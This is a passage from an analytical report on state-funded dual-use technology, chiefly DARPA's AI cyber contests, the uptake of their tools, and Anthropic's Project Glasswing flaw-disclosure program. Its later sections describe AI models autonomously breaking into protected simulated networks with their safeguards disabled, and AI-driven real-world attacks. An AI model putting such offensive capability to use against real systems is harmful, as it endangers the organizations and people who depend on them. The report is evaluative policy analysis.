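By the rule above, hypersonic missiles are offensive. Directed energy is closer to protective, since one of its main uses is shooting down drones and missiles. The other four are general-purpose. Biomanufacturing could produce vaccines or explosives, and applied AI covers almost anything.

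The fields come from a program that aims, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering (2025), to keep the American military "the most lethal and dominant fighting force in the world". The agreement's 12-month goal of battlefield evaluations is a clear test of transition into use, In-Q-Tel's old weakness. A laser that protects a base and a missile that destroys one would both pass this test, but a tool that protects hospitals would count only if a military command tried it.

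The arrangement still allows investment in protective technology. In-Q-Tel can also look at "enabling technology areas" outside the six, which could include secure software or methods for checking AI systems, but somebody in the department would have to ask for them.

### Funds in Europe and Britain

European governments have copied parts of the model. The NATO Innovation Fund has about €1 billion from 24 NATO members, not including the United States. It invests in startups whose technology serves defense, security and resilience. Its first four direct investments, in 2024, were in uncrewed ground vehicles (ARX Robotics), AI chips (Fractile), lightweight materials (iCOMAT) and manufacturing in orbit (Space Forge). All four technologies are general-purpose, although an army could mount a weapon on the vehicles.

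Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund dates from 2018 and works with the state-owned British Business Bank. It looks for dual-use products, meaning those with both military and civilian uses. It has invested in Quantum Motion, which is developing quantum computers. These could help design new materials, but they also threaten today's encryption, so a government that pays for them has a strong reason to pay for quantum-safe encryption as well.

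Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, the newest of the three, has up to £500 million to build up the country's AI industry. An early project, OpenBind, collects data on how drug molecules attach to proteins. It will probably lead to better medicines, which makes it the most clearly beneficial item on these lists, though its data count as general-purpose under the rule.

The mandates serve an alliance, a country's security agencies, or a national industry. All three kinds are concerned with the sponsor's strength, so a company that helped attackers and defenders equally could satisfy any of them. Offensive products would be ruled out only if a mandate's terms explicitly excluded them.

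### How small the public sums are

Private investors have meanwhile put much more money into defense start-ups. According to Crunchbase figures reported by Tech Times, start-ups serving the military, national security agencies and police raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025, then a record, and $1.6 billion in 2020.

| Source of money | Amount |
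|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel's public funding, per year | About $100 million |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit, in total | Up to £500 million |
| NATO Innovation Fund, in total | About €1 billion |
| US authorization for offensive cyber programs, 2025 | $1 billion |
| Anduril's fundraising round, May 2026 | $5 billion |
| Private investment in defense start-ups, January to May 2026 | $14.6 billion |
| US Army contract with Anduril, over ten years | Up to $20 billion |

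In-Q-Tel receives about $100 million a year, or about $42 million in five months, so private investors put in roughly $350 for each dollar it receives. Anduril's round alone equals 50 years of In-Q-Tel's public funding. A fund this size cannot change the industry's direction through spending alone, even if it invests only in protective technology. It could still matter to a few young companies that other investors overlook.

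The government has far more influence as a customer than as an investor. The Army's contract with Anduril to counter drones, which is defensive work, averages up to $2 billion a year, or 20 times In-Q-Tel's annual funding. An order that size gives investors a reason to finance more companies that stop drones. The $1 billion for offensive hacking, which Lin called "only a down payment", gives them a similar reason to look for more companies like Twenty.

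## Cybersecurity contests: what DARPA's challenges produced

DARPA, the Pentagon research agency, has run two large contests for cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, confirm and repair security flaws without human help. The first contest rewarded both attack and defense. The second gave most of its points for repair, so it is a good test of whether prize money can steer a dual-use technology toward defense.

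### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, machines competed against each other. Each of the seven finalists ran its own copies of the same custom programs. When a machine found a flaw, it could repair its own copy, attack its rivals' copies, or both. It earned points for successful attacks and for keeping its own programs working and secure.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the second contest, describes the first contest's setting as a controlled testbed of simplified binaries, which are programs in the machine code that computers run rather than the source code that people write. The binaries ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. No hospital or power company used DECREE, so the competing machines could not be deployed directly on real networks.

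Mayhem, a system from ForAllSecure, a start-up founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, won the contest and $2 million. The company rebuilt Mayhem as a commercial product for testing ordinary software, and in 2020 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $45 million to spread it through the armed forces. Bugcrowd, which pays outside hackers to find flaws in its customers' software, bought ForAllSecure in 2025.

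Mayhem came into regular use, though the large government contract took almost four years. It is unclear how much of this the contest caused. In the same year as the final, Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that automatically tests open-source programs for flaws, so automated flaw-finding was also advancing without DARPA's prize.

### Forty-two teams, then seven

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025. This time entrants worked on the source code of real open-source programs, which anyone can read, copy and use, and they could use large language models, which did not exist in 2016. ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research, joined as a second sponsor in March 2024 and committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

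Forty-two teams entered, and in August 2024 the organizers tested their entries on five open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the Nginx web server. DARPA (2024) reported that the entries together found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. They also found a real flaw in the SQLite database. The top seven teams each received $2 million and had a year to improve their systems. To take the money and compete in the final, they had to agree to release those systems as open-source software.

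The semifinal also exposed a mistake in the rules. A team could score for a repair only if it had first proved that the flaw existed, which held back systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The organizers dropped this condition for the final.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had the contest's database and the code of all seven systems, give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, and no human could intervene. Each team had $85,000 to spend on Microsoft's cloud and $50,000 in credits for commercial language models. The systems could reach only those models and a few approved resources on the internet.

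The organizers set 48 scored tasks using 24 projects. The projects included curl, which transfers data over networks; Wireshark, a network analyzer with 4.9 million lines of code; and several programs for handling medical records and images. In 32 of the tasks, the system had six hours to check a recent change to a program. In the other 16, it had 12 hours to search the entire program.

The tasks contained 63 planted flaws that counted toward the score, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs. Most were new flaws modeled on old ones, because the fix for an old flaw might have been in a language model's training data.

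### How one flaw earned points

A system could earn points in four ways:

- **Proof (1 to 2 points):** an input that reliably makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave.
- **Patch (3 to 6 points):** a change to the code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working.
- **Judged warning (0.5 to 1 point):** a correct verdict on whether a warning from a code scanner describes a real flaw.
- **Linked report (a bonus of up to 7 points, or a penalty):** a statement of which proof, patch and warning belong to the same flaw.

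The official guide from AIxCC (2025) gives the formulas. A submission made at the start of a task earns full points, and its value falls steadily to half by the deadline:

multiplier = 0.5 + time left / (2 × total time)

Suppose a system has 12 hours to search a program. It proves a flaw after three hours, patches it after six, and correctly links the proof to the patch. The link earns half their combined value.

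| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, 9 hours left | 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) | 1.75 |
| Patch, 6 hours left | 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) | 4.50 |
| Correct link | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.50) | 3.13 |
| Total | | 9.38 |

A system that stopped after the proof would earn 1.75 points, less than a fifth of the total. If the organizers had also sent a scanner warning about this flaw, judging the warning correctly would add up to one point, and including it in the link would add three.

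A bad patch costs points. Suppose the patch in the example does not remove the flaw. It then scores zero, and the link becomes a penalty of half the proof's value, or 0.88, so 0.88 points remain. The organizers also multiply a system's points on each task by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions on that task that were correct. One correct submission out of three gives a multiplier of 0.80 and a final score of 0.70. The team would have done better to submit the proof and stop. Zhang and colleagues put the largest penalty for a wrong link at seven points, though the guide's formula never takes away more than four.

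To score, a patch had to withstand every proof of the flaw that the teams and organizers had produced, and the program still had to pass its tests. The guide also bans "Superman defenses", which hide a flaw in a way no programmer would accept. In its example, a program releases the same piece of memory twice, and a system stops the error by deleting every instruction that releases memory. The program would then use more and more memory.

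Systems could not attack each other, so they could score highly only by repairing a lot of code. The final scores show how much this affected the ranking.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Judged warnings | Linked reports | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
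| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

42-b3yond-6ug came sixth because a bug in its software lost it most of its patch points. It would have come second and won $3 million if the scoring had counted only proofs. Theori earned more points than Trail of Bits before the accuracy adjustment, but so many of its submissions were wrong that it fell to third place, which paid $1.5 million less than second.

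The scoring rule clearly favored repair. But a system usually has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and the open-source condition applied to the whole system, including the part that finds flaws. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt the designs to produce attacks automatically. They respond that the systems also repair what they find, which is true, but an attacker can use the flaw-finding part without the rest. The attacker would still have to do more work to turn a crash into a break-in.

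### Fifty-four found, forty-three repaired

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

Some accounts give lower figures, with 77% of the planted flaws found and 61% patched. These come from the slides that program manager Andrew Carney presented at the prize ceremony (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), which put the number of planted flaws at 70. The organizers later corrected this to 63, but the systems' results did not change. They had found 54 flaws and patched 43. DARPA's corrected announcement wrongly describes the 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched. The teams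 patched 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found.

These totals combine seven systems, so a defender who installed only the winning one would get rather less than they suggest. Team Atlanta's winning system found 43 flaws and patched 31, by the counts in Zhang and colleagues' study. Trail of Bits (2025) reported that its second-place system found 28 and patched 19.

In the semifinal, the entries found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes by the final. The teams' work must account for part of this improvement, but the language models also improved over that year, and the organizers changed the programs and the rules.

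Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the teams' scores to reliability. Wireshark's test files filled about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems of the second- and third-placed teams. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory, and its system then produced little except more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring to the end. A hospital would care more about reliability than about a clever method of finding flaws.

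### How many real flaws?

Because the tasks used real programs, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these flaws, six in C programs and 12 in Java. It also announced 11 patches, all for Java. The later study counts 25 such flaws across ten projects, and 12 patches.

Neither source explains the difference. Carney's slides marked the details as pending disclosure to the programs' maintainers, and Zhang and colleagues had later data, so some flaws may have passed review after the announcement. The count also depends on whether similar crashes are counted as one flaw or several. Nine of the 25 were in a single program, the document library PDFBox, and several of those nine were the same kind of error. Twenty-five is the better figure to cite because it is more recent and comes with a list.

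Many of the listed flaws make a program crash or run out of memory, which can take a service offline but does not necessarily let an attacker in. Still, finding real flaws in widely used software is better evidence of usefulness than finding planted ones, and all seven systems found at least one real flaw.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA announced that the systems cost about $152 "per competition task" and compared this with the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The $152 figure is the cost per task, which is not the same as the cost per repaired flaw.

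Carney's slides define the $152 figure as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a judged warning or a linked report. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models, which at $152 each gives about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 430 submissions that were not proofs, so at least 1,900 of the successes must have been proofs, mostly repeated proofs of the same flaws.

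Dividing the same $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates what a single system would cost, because several teams often paid to repair the same flaw. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 and produced 31 correct patches, or roughly $3,300 per patch. That is cheap compared with many security experts' fees, but about 20 times the advertised figure. The $3,300 also excludes the cost of having a programmer check each patch and of building the systems, for which the finalists had received $14 million in semifinal prizes alone.

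### What simpler tools could do

The results don't show how much the contest added, because older or simpler tools might have found and repaired many of the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. Some of them belonged to Team Atlanta or worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organized the contest for DARPA, so they had good reason to make the contest look good. Their findings are more credible because they are not especially flattering to it.

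They looked for flaws with an ordinary fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and records which ones crash it. Fuzzers are decades old and don't need a language model. This one found 34 of the 63 planted flaws.

It found 30 of 40 flaws in the C programs but only four of 23 in the Java programs. The Java programs require highly structured input, such as a valid spreadsheet, and usually reject a randomly changed file at once. The organizers had also made some of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted to test repair.

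The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which is the best evidence that they advanced the technology. Fifteen of these were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code. A language model can read the change, work out what input would reach the faulty line, and write that input. Three teams that used little more than standard fuzzers and language models each found several of the 22 flaws.

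The researchers also tested repair with Claude Code, a general coding agent that Anthropic sells, using a language model that the contestants could also have used. It correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws, for about $120 in model fees. MultiRetrieval, a small patching agent from Team Atlanta's system, patched 31. Together, the two agents patched 36 distinct flaws.

The contest systems patched 16 flaws that neither agent could, but failed on nine that at least one agent patched. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied these simple techniques would have finished in the top three.

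The comparison is somewhat unfair to the contestants. The researchers gave both agents a working proof of every flaw, while a contest system usually had to find the flaw first. The fuzzer and the agents also had three runs each, in a laboratory where nothing else competed for disk space or time. It is fairer to compare only the flaws for which a system had a proof. Claude Code patched 33 of 63, or 52%, and Team Atlanta patched 31 of the 43 it found, or about 72%. This probably favors Team Atlanta a little, since flaws that are easy to find may also be easy to repair.

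### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The figures for Claude Code and MultiRetrieval include only patches that passed human review. Many more had passed the automatic checks, which confirmed that the program still compiled, passed its tests, and no longer crashed on the input known to trigger the bug.

| Agent | Passed the automatic checks | Rejected by reviewers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
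| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent often made it stop after a fixed number of steps instead of correcting the loop. Other patches removed the flaw but broke something else. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it draw the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Another removed an instruction that releases memory, so the program's memory use slowly grew.

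The best contest systems produced wrong patches less often. Zhang and colleagues put the share at 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. The comparison with the two agents is rough, because these percentages match the contest's records of rejected submissions, whereas reviewers read the agents' patches one by one. The more accurate systems usually tested a patch against several proofs, ran a fuzzer on the repaired program, or used a language model to critique the patch. These checks help defenders because they improve repair and give attackers very little.

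*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch that blocks the known proof of a flaw but breaks part of the program is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it hides the flaw and gives false assurance. This is a little too strong, since such a patch may still stop an attacker who knows only that attack. The paper also points out that developers increasingly train AI models on patches that passed automatic tests. If a fifth of those patches are wrong, the next model learns to write more faulty patches.

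*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found worse results than the contest's. Only 24.8% of the AI-written security patches it examined were fully correct, and 51.4% neither removed the flaw nor kept the program working. Automatic tests catch such complete failures. The errors in the image library and the endless loops are more dangerous in practice, because somebody has to read the code to notice them, and the organizations with the weakest defenses have the fewest people able to do that.

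### How much the contest advanced the technology

The winning team later repeated the patching test with newer products. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of commercial coding agents and language models, all in their February 2026 versions, on the same 63 flaws. The team again supplied the proofs and used each product's default settings.

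The best combinations correctly patched about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. All seven contest systems together had patched 43. Within about seven months of the final, one general-purpose product could repair as many of the planted flaws as the seven specialized systems combined, if someone had already found them. The researchers ran each combination only once, so a difference of two or three patches means little, but the improvement over 2025 is too large to be luck.

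Human review was still necessary because about 20% of the best combinations' patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. Of 145 such patches that the researchers examined, 55 changed the program's normal behavior, which was the most common fault. One planted flaw imitated the famous weakness in Log4j, a Java component that records what a program does. The correct repair is to switch off a feature that fetches data from other computers, but many agents left it on and only restricted the kinds of connection it could use.

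On this evidence, the contest moved automated repair forward by months rather than years. The contest systems depended on commercial language models, which were improving anyway. About 94% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. AI companies were also developing their own security tools. Without the contest, general coding agents would probably have become about as good at repair by early 2026.

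That estimate leaves out some of what the contest produced. Discovery is harder to judge because the 2026 test supplied the proofs. The contestants also learned how to keep a large automated system running on unfamiliar code for days, and they left a collection of flaws that other researchers can use to test repair systems. *Prism* (2026) describes a patching system that repaired 77 of 92 flaws from the contest, including 13 of the 21 whose crash reports did not mention the place that needed repair. Such a shared test is a public good, and it steers later work toward repair at little extra cost.

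Zhang and colleagues regard the contest's methods and the newer models as complementary. Language models still invent facts and give different answers on different runs, so it remains useful to combine them with fuzzers and other conventional tools. This is plausible, and Georgia Tech (2026) reports that their paper was a runner-up for a distinguished paper award at USENIX Security, a leading conference. But the combination also helps attackers find flaws, the task at which the contest systems most clearly beat the older tools.

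A few months' head start in repair could still be valuable if defenders use it. In the earlier model of software flaws, better tools for both sides help the attacker unless defenders close more than half of the flaws they find. The seven systems together patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. If 60% of the organizations that run a program install its patches, defenders close 48% of the flaws they find (0.8 × 0.6), just below the threshold. If 90% install them, defenders close 72%.

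## From found flaws to fixed flaws: who used the tools

All seven finalists published their systems after the AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025. Seven months later, hardly anyone outside the original teams could run them, although in principle any hospital or power company could download one and start repairing its software.

### Why the released systems sat idle

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, went through the code of all seven systems and found three obstacles.

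The seven teams had each built their own version of roughly the same tools for managing rented computers, limiting spending on language models, and testing patches. Each team had to keep updating its version as cloud and AI companies changed their services. The systems also depended on the contest's cloud, which closed after the final. The winning system needs more than 20 rented machines and cannot examine a new program outside the contest environment. The parts of each system are also hard to separate, so combining one system's flaw-finder with another's patcher requires rebuilding part of one system inside the other.

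Chin and colleagues call the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". This is slightly too harsh, because three teams had since released versions that run on a single computer and a fourth had published instructions for running its system on one. The researchers were also promoting a replacement, which gave them a reason to criticize the existing systems. But their criticism also applied to the winning system, which had no local version and came from a team that included Georgia Tech, where most of them work.

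None of this is surprising, since the contest gave no points for running anywhere else.

Their replacement, OSS-CRS, is a shared platform that runs on an ordinary machine. The user names a program, sets a spending limit and runs three commands. Without a limit, a contest system can spend more than $1,000 an hour on language models. OSS-CRS accepts any program packaged for Google's free testing service, which already covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. The researchers adapted the winning system to the platform and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects, three of them serious.

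In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, took over OSS-CRS as one of its projects. By then the count had risen to 25 flaws in 16 projects (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). The foundation also promised to have people check reports and patches before passing them to the maintainers, who look after the programs and are often volunteers. Those checks are needed because many AI-written patches pass every automatic test but are still wrong.

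In September, 13 months after the final, the foundation's technology chief, Christopher Robinson, was still finalizing a list of the contest's systems. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, 2026) that the foundation would "probably" offer the systems to maintainers. Such delays reduce D, the defenders' gain, in the measure D − A.

### A second prize, for flaws in real software

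After the final, DARPA encouraged adoption by setting aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems to find and fix flaws in important real-world software. A team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in all, and the agency tracked how the teams dealt with maintainers. By the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the Redis database, Cybersecurity Dive reported. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw on average.

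This was a better test than the contest, because the flaws were real and somebody had to accept the repairs. The contest had required only data for a scoring program, so the teams had to change their systems to produce reports a person could read. The 83 flaws had been found, but some may not yet have been fixed.

DARPA also introduced the teams to companies that run critical infrastructure, with much less success. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, said some companies did not see how the software would work on their equipment, others thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. Software that was better at finding flaws would not remove any of these obstacles.

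Work on medical devices went better. Trail of Bits, which came second in the contest, worked with the US Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in them. One of its engineers said that the project had fixed many by working closely with healthcare providers and their suppliers. The contest had supplied source code, but device software usually comes as machine code, so Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system. The team could still use its experience from the contest, and the department gave it access to the hospitals and manufacturers.

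Companies that never sign an agreement may also get some protection, because equipment makers build open-source components into their products. A fix to Linux or Redis can reach a pump controller if the manufacturer updates it.

### Anthropic's private program

In April 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, started Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to release to the public, so that defenders could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. This is differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier, or on better terms, than everyone else. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the program later added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

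The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of 97 (6%) that they had patched, according to the results Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

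The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and found it weird that almost nothing had been patched. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote, "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," and said Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

Anthropic had offered three explanations for the small number of patches. Most reports were only weeks old, and the usual deadline before publication is 90 days. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the company had probably undercounted the patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

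The first explanation can now be tested. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the open-source work, and this is how it stood on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
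| Patched and installed by users | Unknown |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, as some maintainers had asked, so not every row is a subset of the one above it.

With more time, the patched share doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, 61% of those early flaws would still have been open more than five months later. The true share is probably higher, since many of the patches must have been for later reports.

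The comparison is imperfect. The November record covers every Claude model, and according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company had just removed many duplicates from its totals. The figure from May might have included some of those duplicates. Maintainers may also reasonably decide never to fix a flaw that an attacker could not reach in practice. Still, how recent the reports are cannot explain most of the shortfall.

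Anthropic's disclosure practice partly answers Schneier's complaint about secrecy. For each flaw, the company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the details and later releases the details, so anyone can check that they match. Dozens of flaws in programs such as OpenSSL, Wireshark and LibreOffice are now public under their official identification numbers. Outsiders still have to take the company's word for the number of candidates and for most of the unpatched flaws. But the low patch rate looks less suspicious given what maintainers with no stake in Anthropic's reputation have been saying.

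### Where a flaw gets stuck

After a flaw is found, several people must confirm that it is real, report it privately, write a fix, release a new version of the program, and install that version before the fix protects anyone.

**Confirming.** Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer program installed billions of times. In early 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because so many of the reports were AI-written nonsense. By autumn the reports were of acceptable quality, but there were overwhelmingly many of them. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg described reports as easy to generate and hard to process. Each one takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Confirmed flaws are usually quick to fix.

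Anthropic's figures fit this account. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only a sixth of the total, so the main difficulty is the backlog rather than false alarms. Some of the work can be done before a maintainer sees anything. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

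The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now get about 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. About 30% of the reports reaching Akrites, a new clearinghouse for open-source flaws that Robinson also helps to run, are duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

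Duplicate reports are a nuisance to maintainers, but they help predict which flaws attackers will find. If honest researchers with similar tools find the same flaws, criminals with those tools will probably find them too. In the earlier model of software flaws, this overlap favors the defender only for flaws that someone then repairs.

Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, by Anthropic's count in May. That average covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Some flaws will never be patched because the projects they are in have been abandoned or retired. Robinson estimates that 16% to 40% of open-source projects are in this state but still in use.

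Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of another Anthropic product, using a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, when the open-source projects had patched 97. Paid staff with authority over the code evidently matter more at this stage than a stronger model. Developers of the Linux kernel, which many companies pay programmers to work on, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn.

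**Releasing.** A fix can sit in a project's main code without reaching the released versions that people use. The security researcher Roi Nisimi calls these cases backport gaps. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says they used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. That also helps attackers, because the fix in the main code shows where the flaw is. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether a flaw must reach this stage to count as patched. Its record describes a patched flaw as one with a released fix, but its glossary requires only that a patch has "landed".

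Nobody counts how many users install the patches, and Anthropic warns that its figure for patched flaws does not mean that users have installed them. The time to install patches is also getting shorter. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build a working attack from public clues before maintainers are ready to announce a flaw.

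Most outsiders could not get the contest's systems to run, whereas Glasswing found more flaws than people could check and then reported more than maintainers could fix. The open-source projects in Anthropic's record have closed 12% of the flaws reported to them, far below the half that defenders need in the earlier model. Users still have to install the fixes after that.

Funding has begun to shift toward repairing flaws. At Akrites, whoever reports a flaw must submit a patch with it, and each member organization lends one to ten engineers. IBM and Red Hat have put $5 billion into a repair service called Lightwell. The US government announced its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. Another coalition, Athena, gives its members repaired versions of programs before the flaws become public. Two large banks prompted its creation, and its members include Cisco and Cloudflare. These early repairs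 are valuable, but they go to the kind of organizations that already had the best defenses, and a small clinic will get them later, if at all.

### What attackers could do by the end of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December, two OpenAI models were breaking into a much better protected network in every completed run, even though AISI had not planted a way in, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the newer model's median cost at $168 per break-in.

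The test conditions favored the models in some ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But criminals will not always need to get past a company's safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only about four months behind the best closed models in AISI's tests, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jump in capability as quickly.

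A program like Glasswing depends on that gap because it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get similar tools. Four months would not have been enough to fix most of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported in the spring.

Real-world attacks lagged behind the tests at first. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the tools involved, which let an AI model carry out a break-in step by step. These tools are dual-use, since their developers originally designed them to test defenses.

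The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected API (an interface that lets programs exchange data). So far, the surge in newly found flaws and the rise in attacks have been largely separate problems, and neither the contest nor Glasswing did much about the attacks. The two problems may not stay separate, because AISI's models found their own way through a hardened network.

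### Would commercial models have done it anyway?

For finding flaws in open-source software, the answer is very probably yes. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by November, against 83 for the follow-on prize. Anthropic's figure includes unchecked reports, but even the 629 known patches are more than seven times the prize's total. AI companies also had a way to develop this ability that did not depend on DARPA. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently.

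The contest's systems could find and repair flaws without human help in August 2025, eight months before Glasswing began. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nighswander responded that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". But eight months is a short lead in this field. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, eight months covered fewer than two doublings.

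Public money bought defenders a lead of several months, but most of it was also wasted because few people outside the teams could use the tools without some fairly dull engineering that nobody had done. OSS-CRS, which made the winning system usable by outsiders, appeared in March 2026 and found a permanent home in April, the month Glasswing started. If the finalists had been required to deliver something that ran on an ordinary computer, maintainers could have spent the autumn and winter working through their flaws before the surge of reports arrived.

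Supporters of the contest can defend its tools better on openness than on price. Anyone can inspect and adapt the open systems, and no company can withdraw them. On price, the finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that a company can easily spend $50,000 or more on a commercial model and find little of interest. But they were talking about competitors, and their own systems rent language models from the same AI companies. At $1,000 an hour, a contest system without a spending limit would also reach $50,000 in about two days.

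Attackers seem to have gained little from the contest. The NCSC named six attack programs in November, and none was a finalist's system. The obstacles that kept hospitals from running the released code would have hindered criminals too. Skilled attackers may have studied the methods without running the systems, but outsiders would not know if they had. On the public evidence, both D and A were small. D was probably a little larger, because the teams used their own systems to get real flaws fixed.

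The medical-device project is the strongest case of work that would not have happened without state investment. AI companies were already scanning popular open-source code without public money, but the software inside an infusion pump is usually secret, comes as machine code, and belongs to a manufacturer that may not want outsiders examining it. A government health department can get that manufacturer and its hospital customers to take part. But another security company might have done the same work if the department had simply hired it.

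## Biosecurity: vaccines, antibodies and DNA screening

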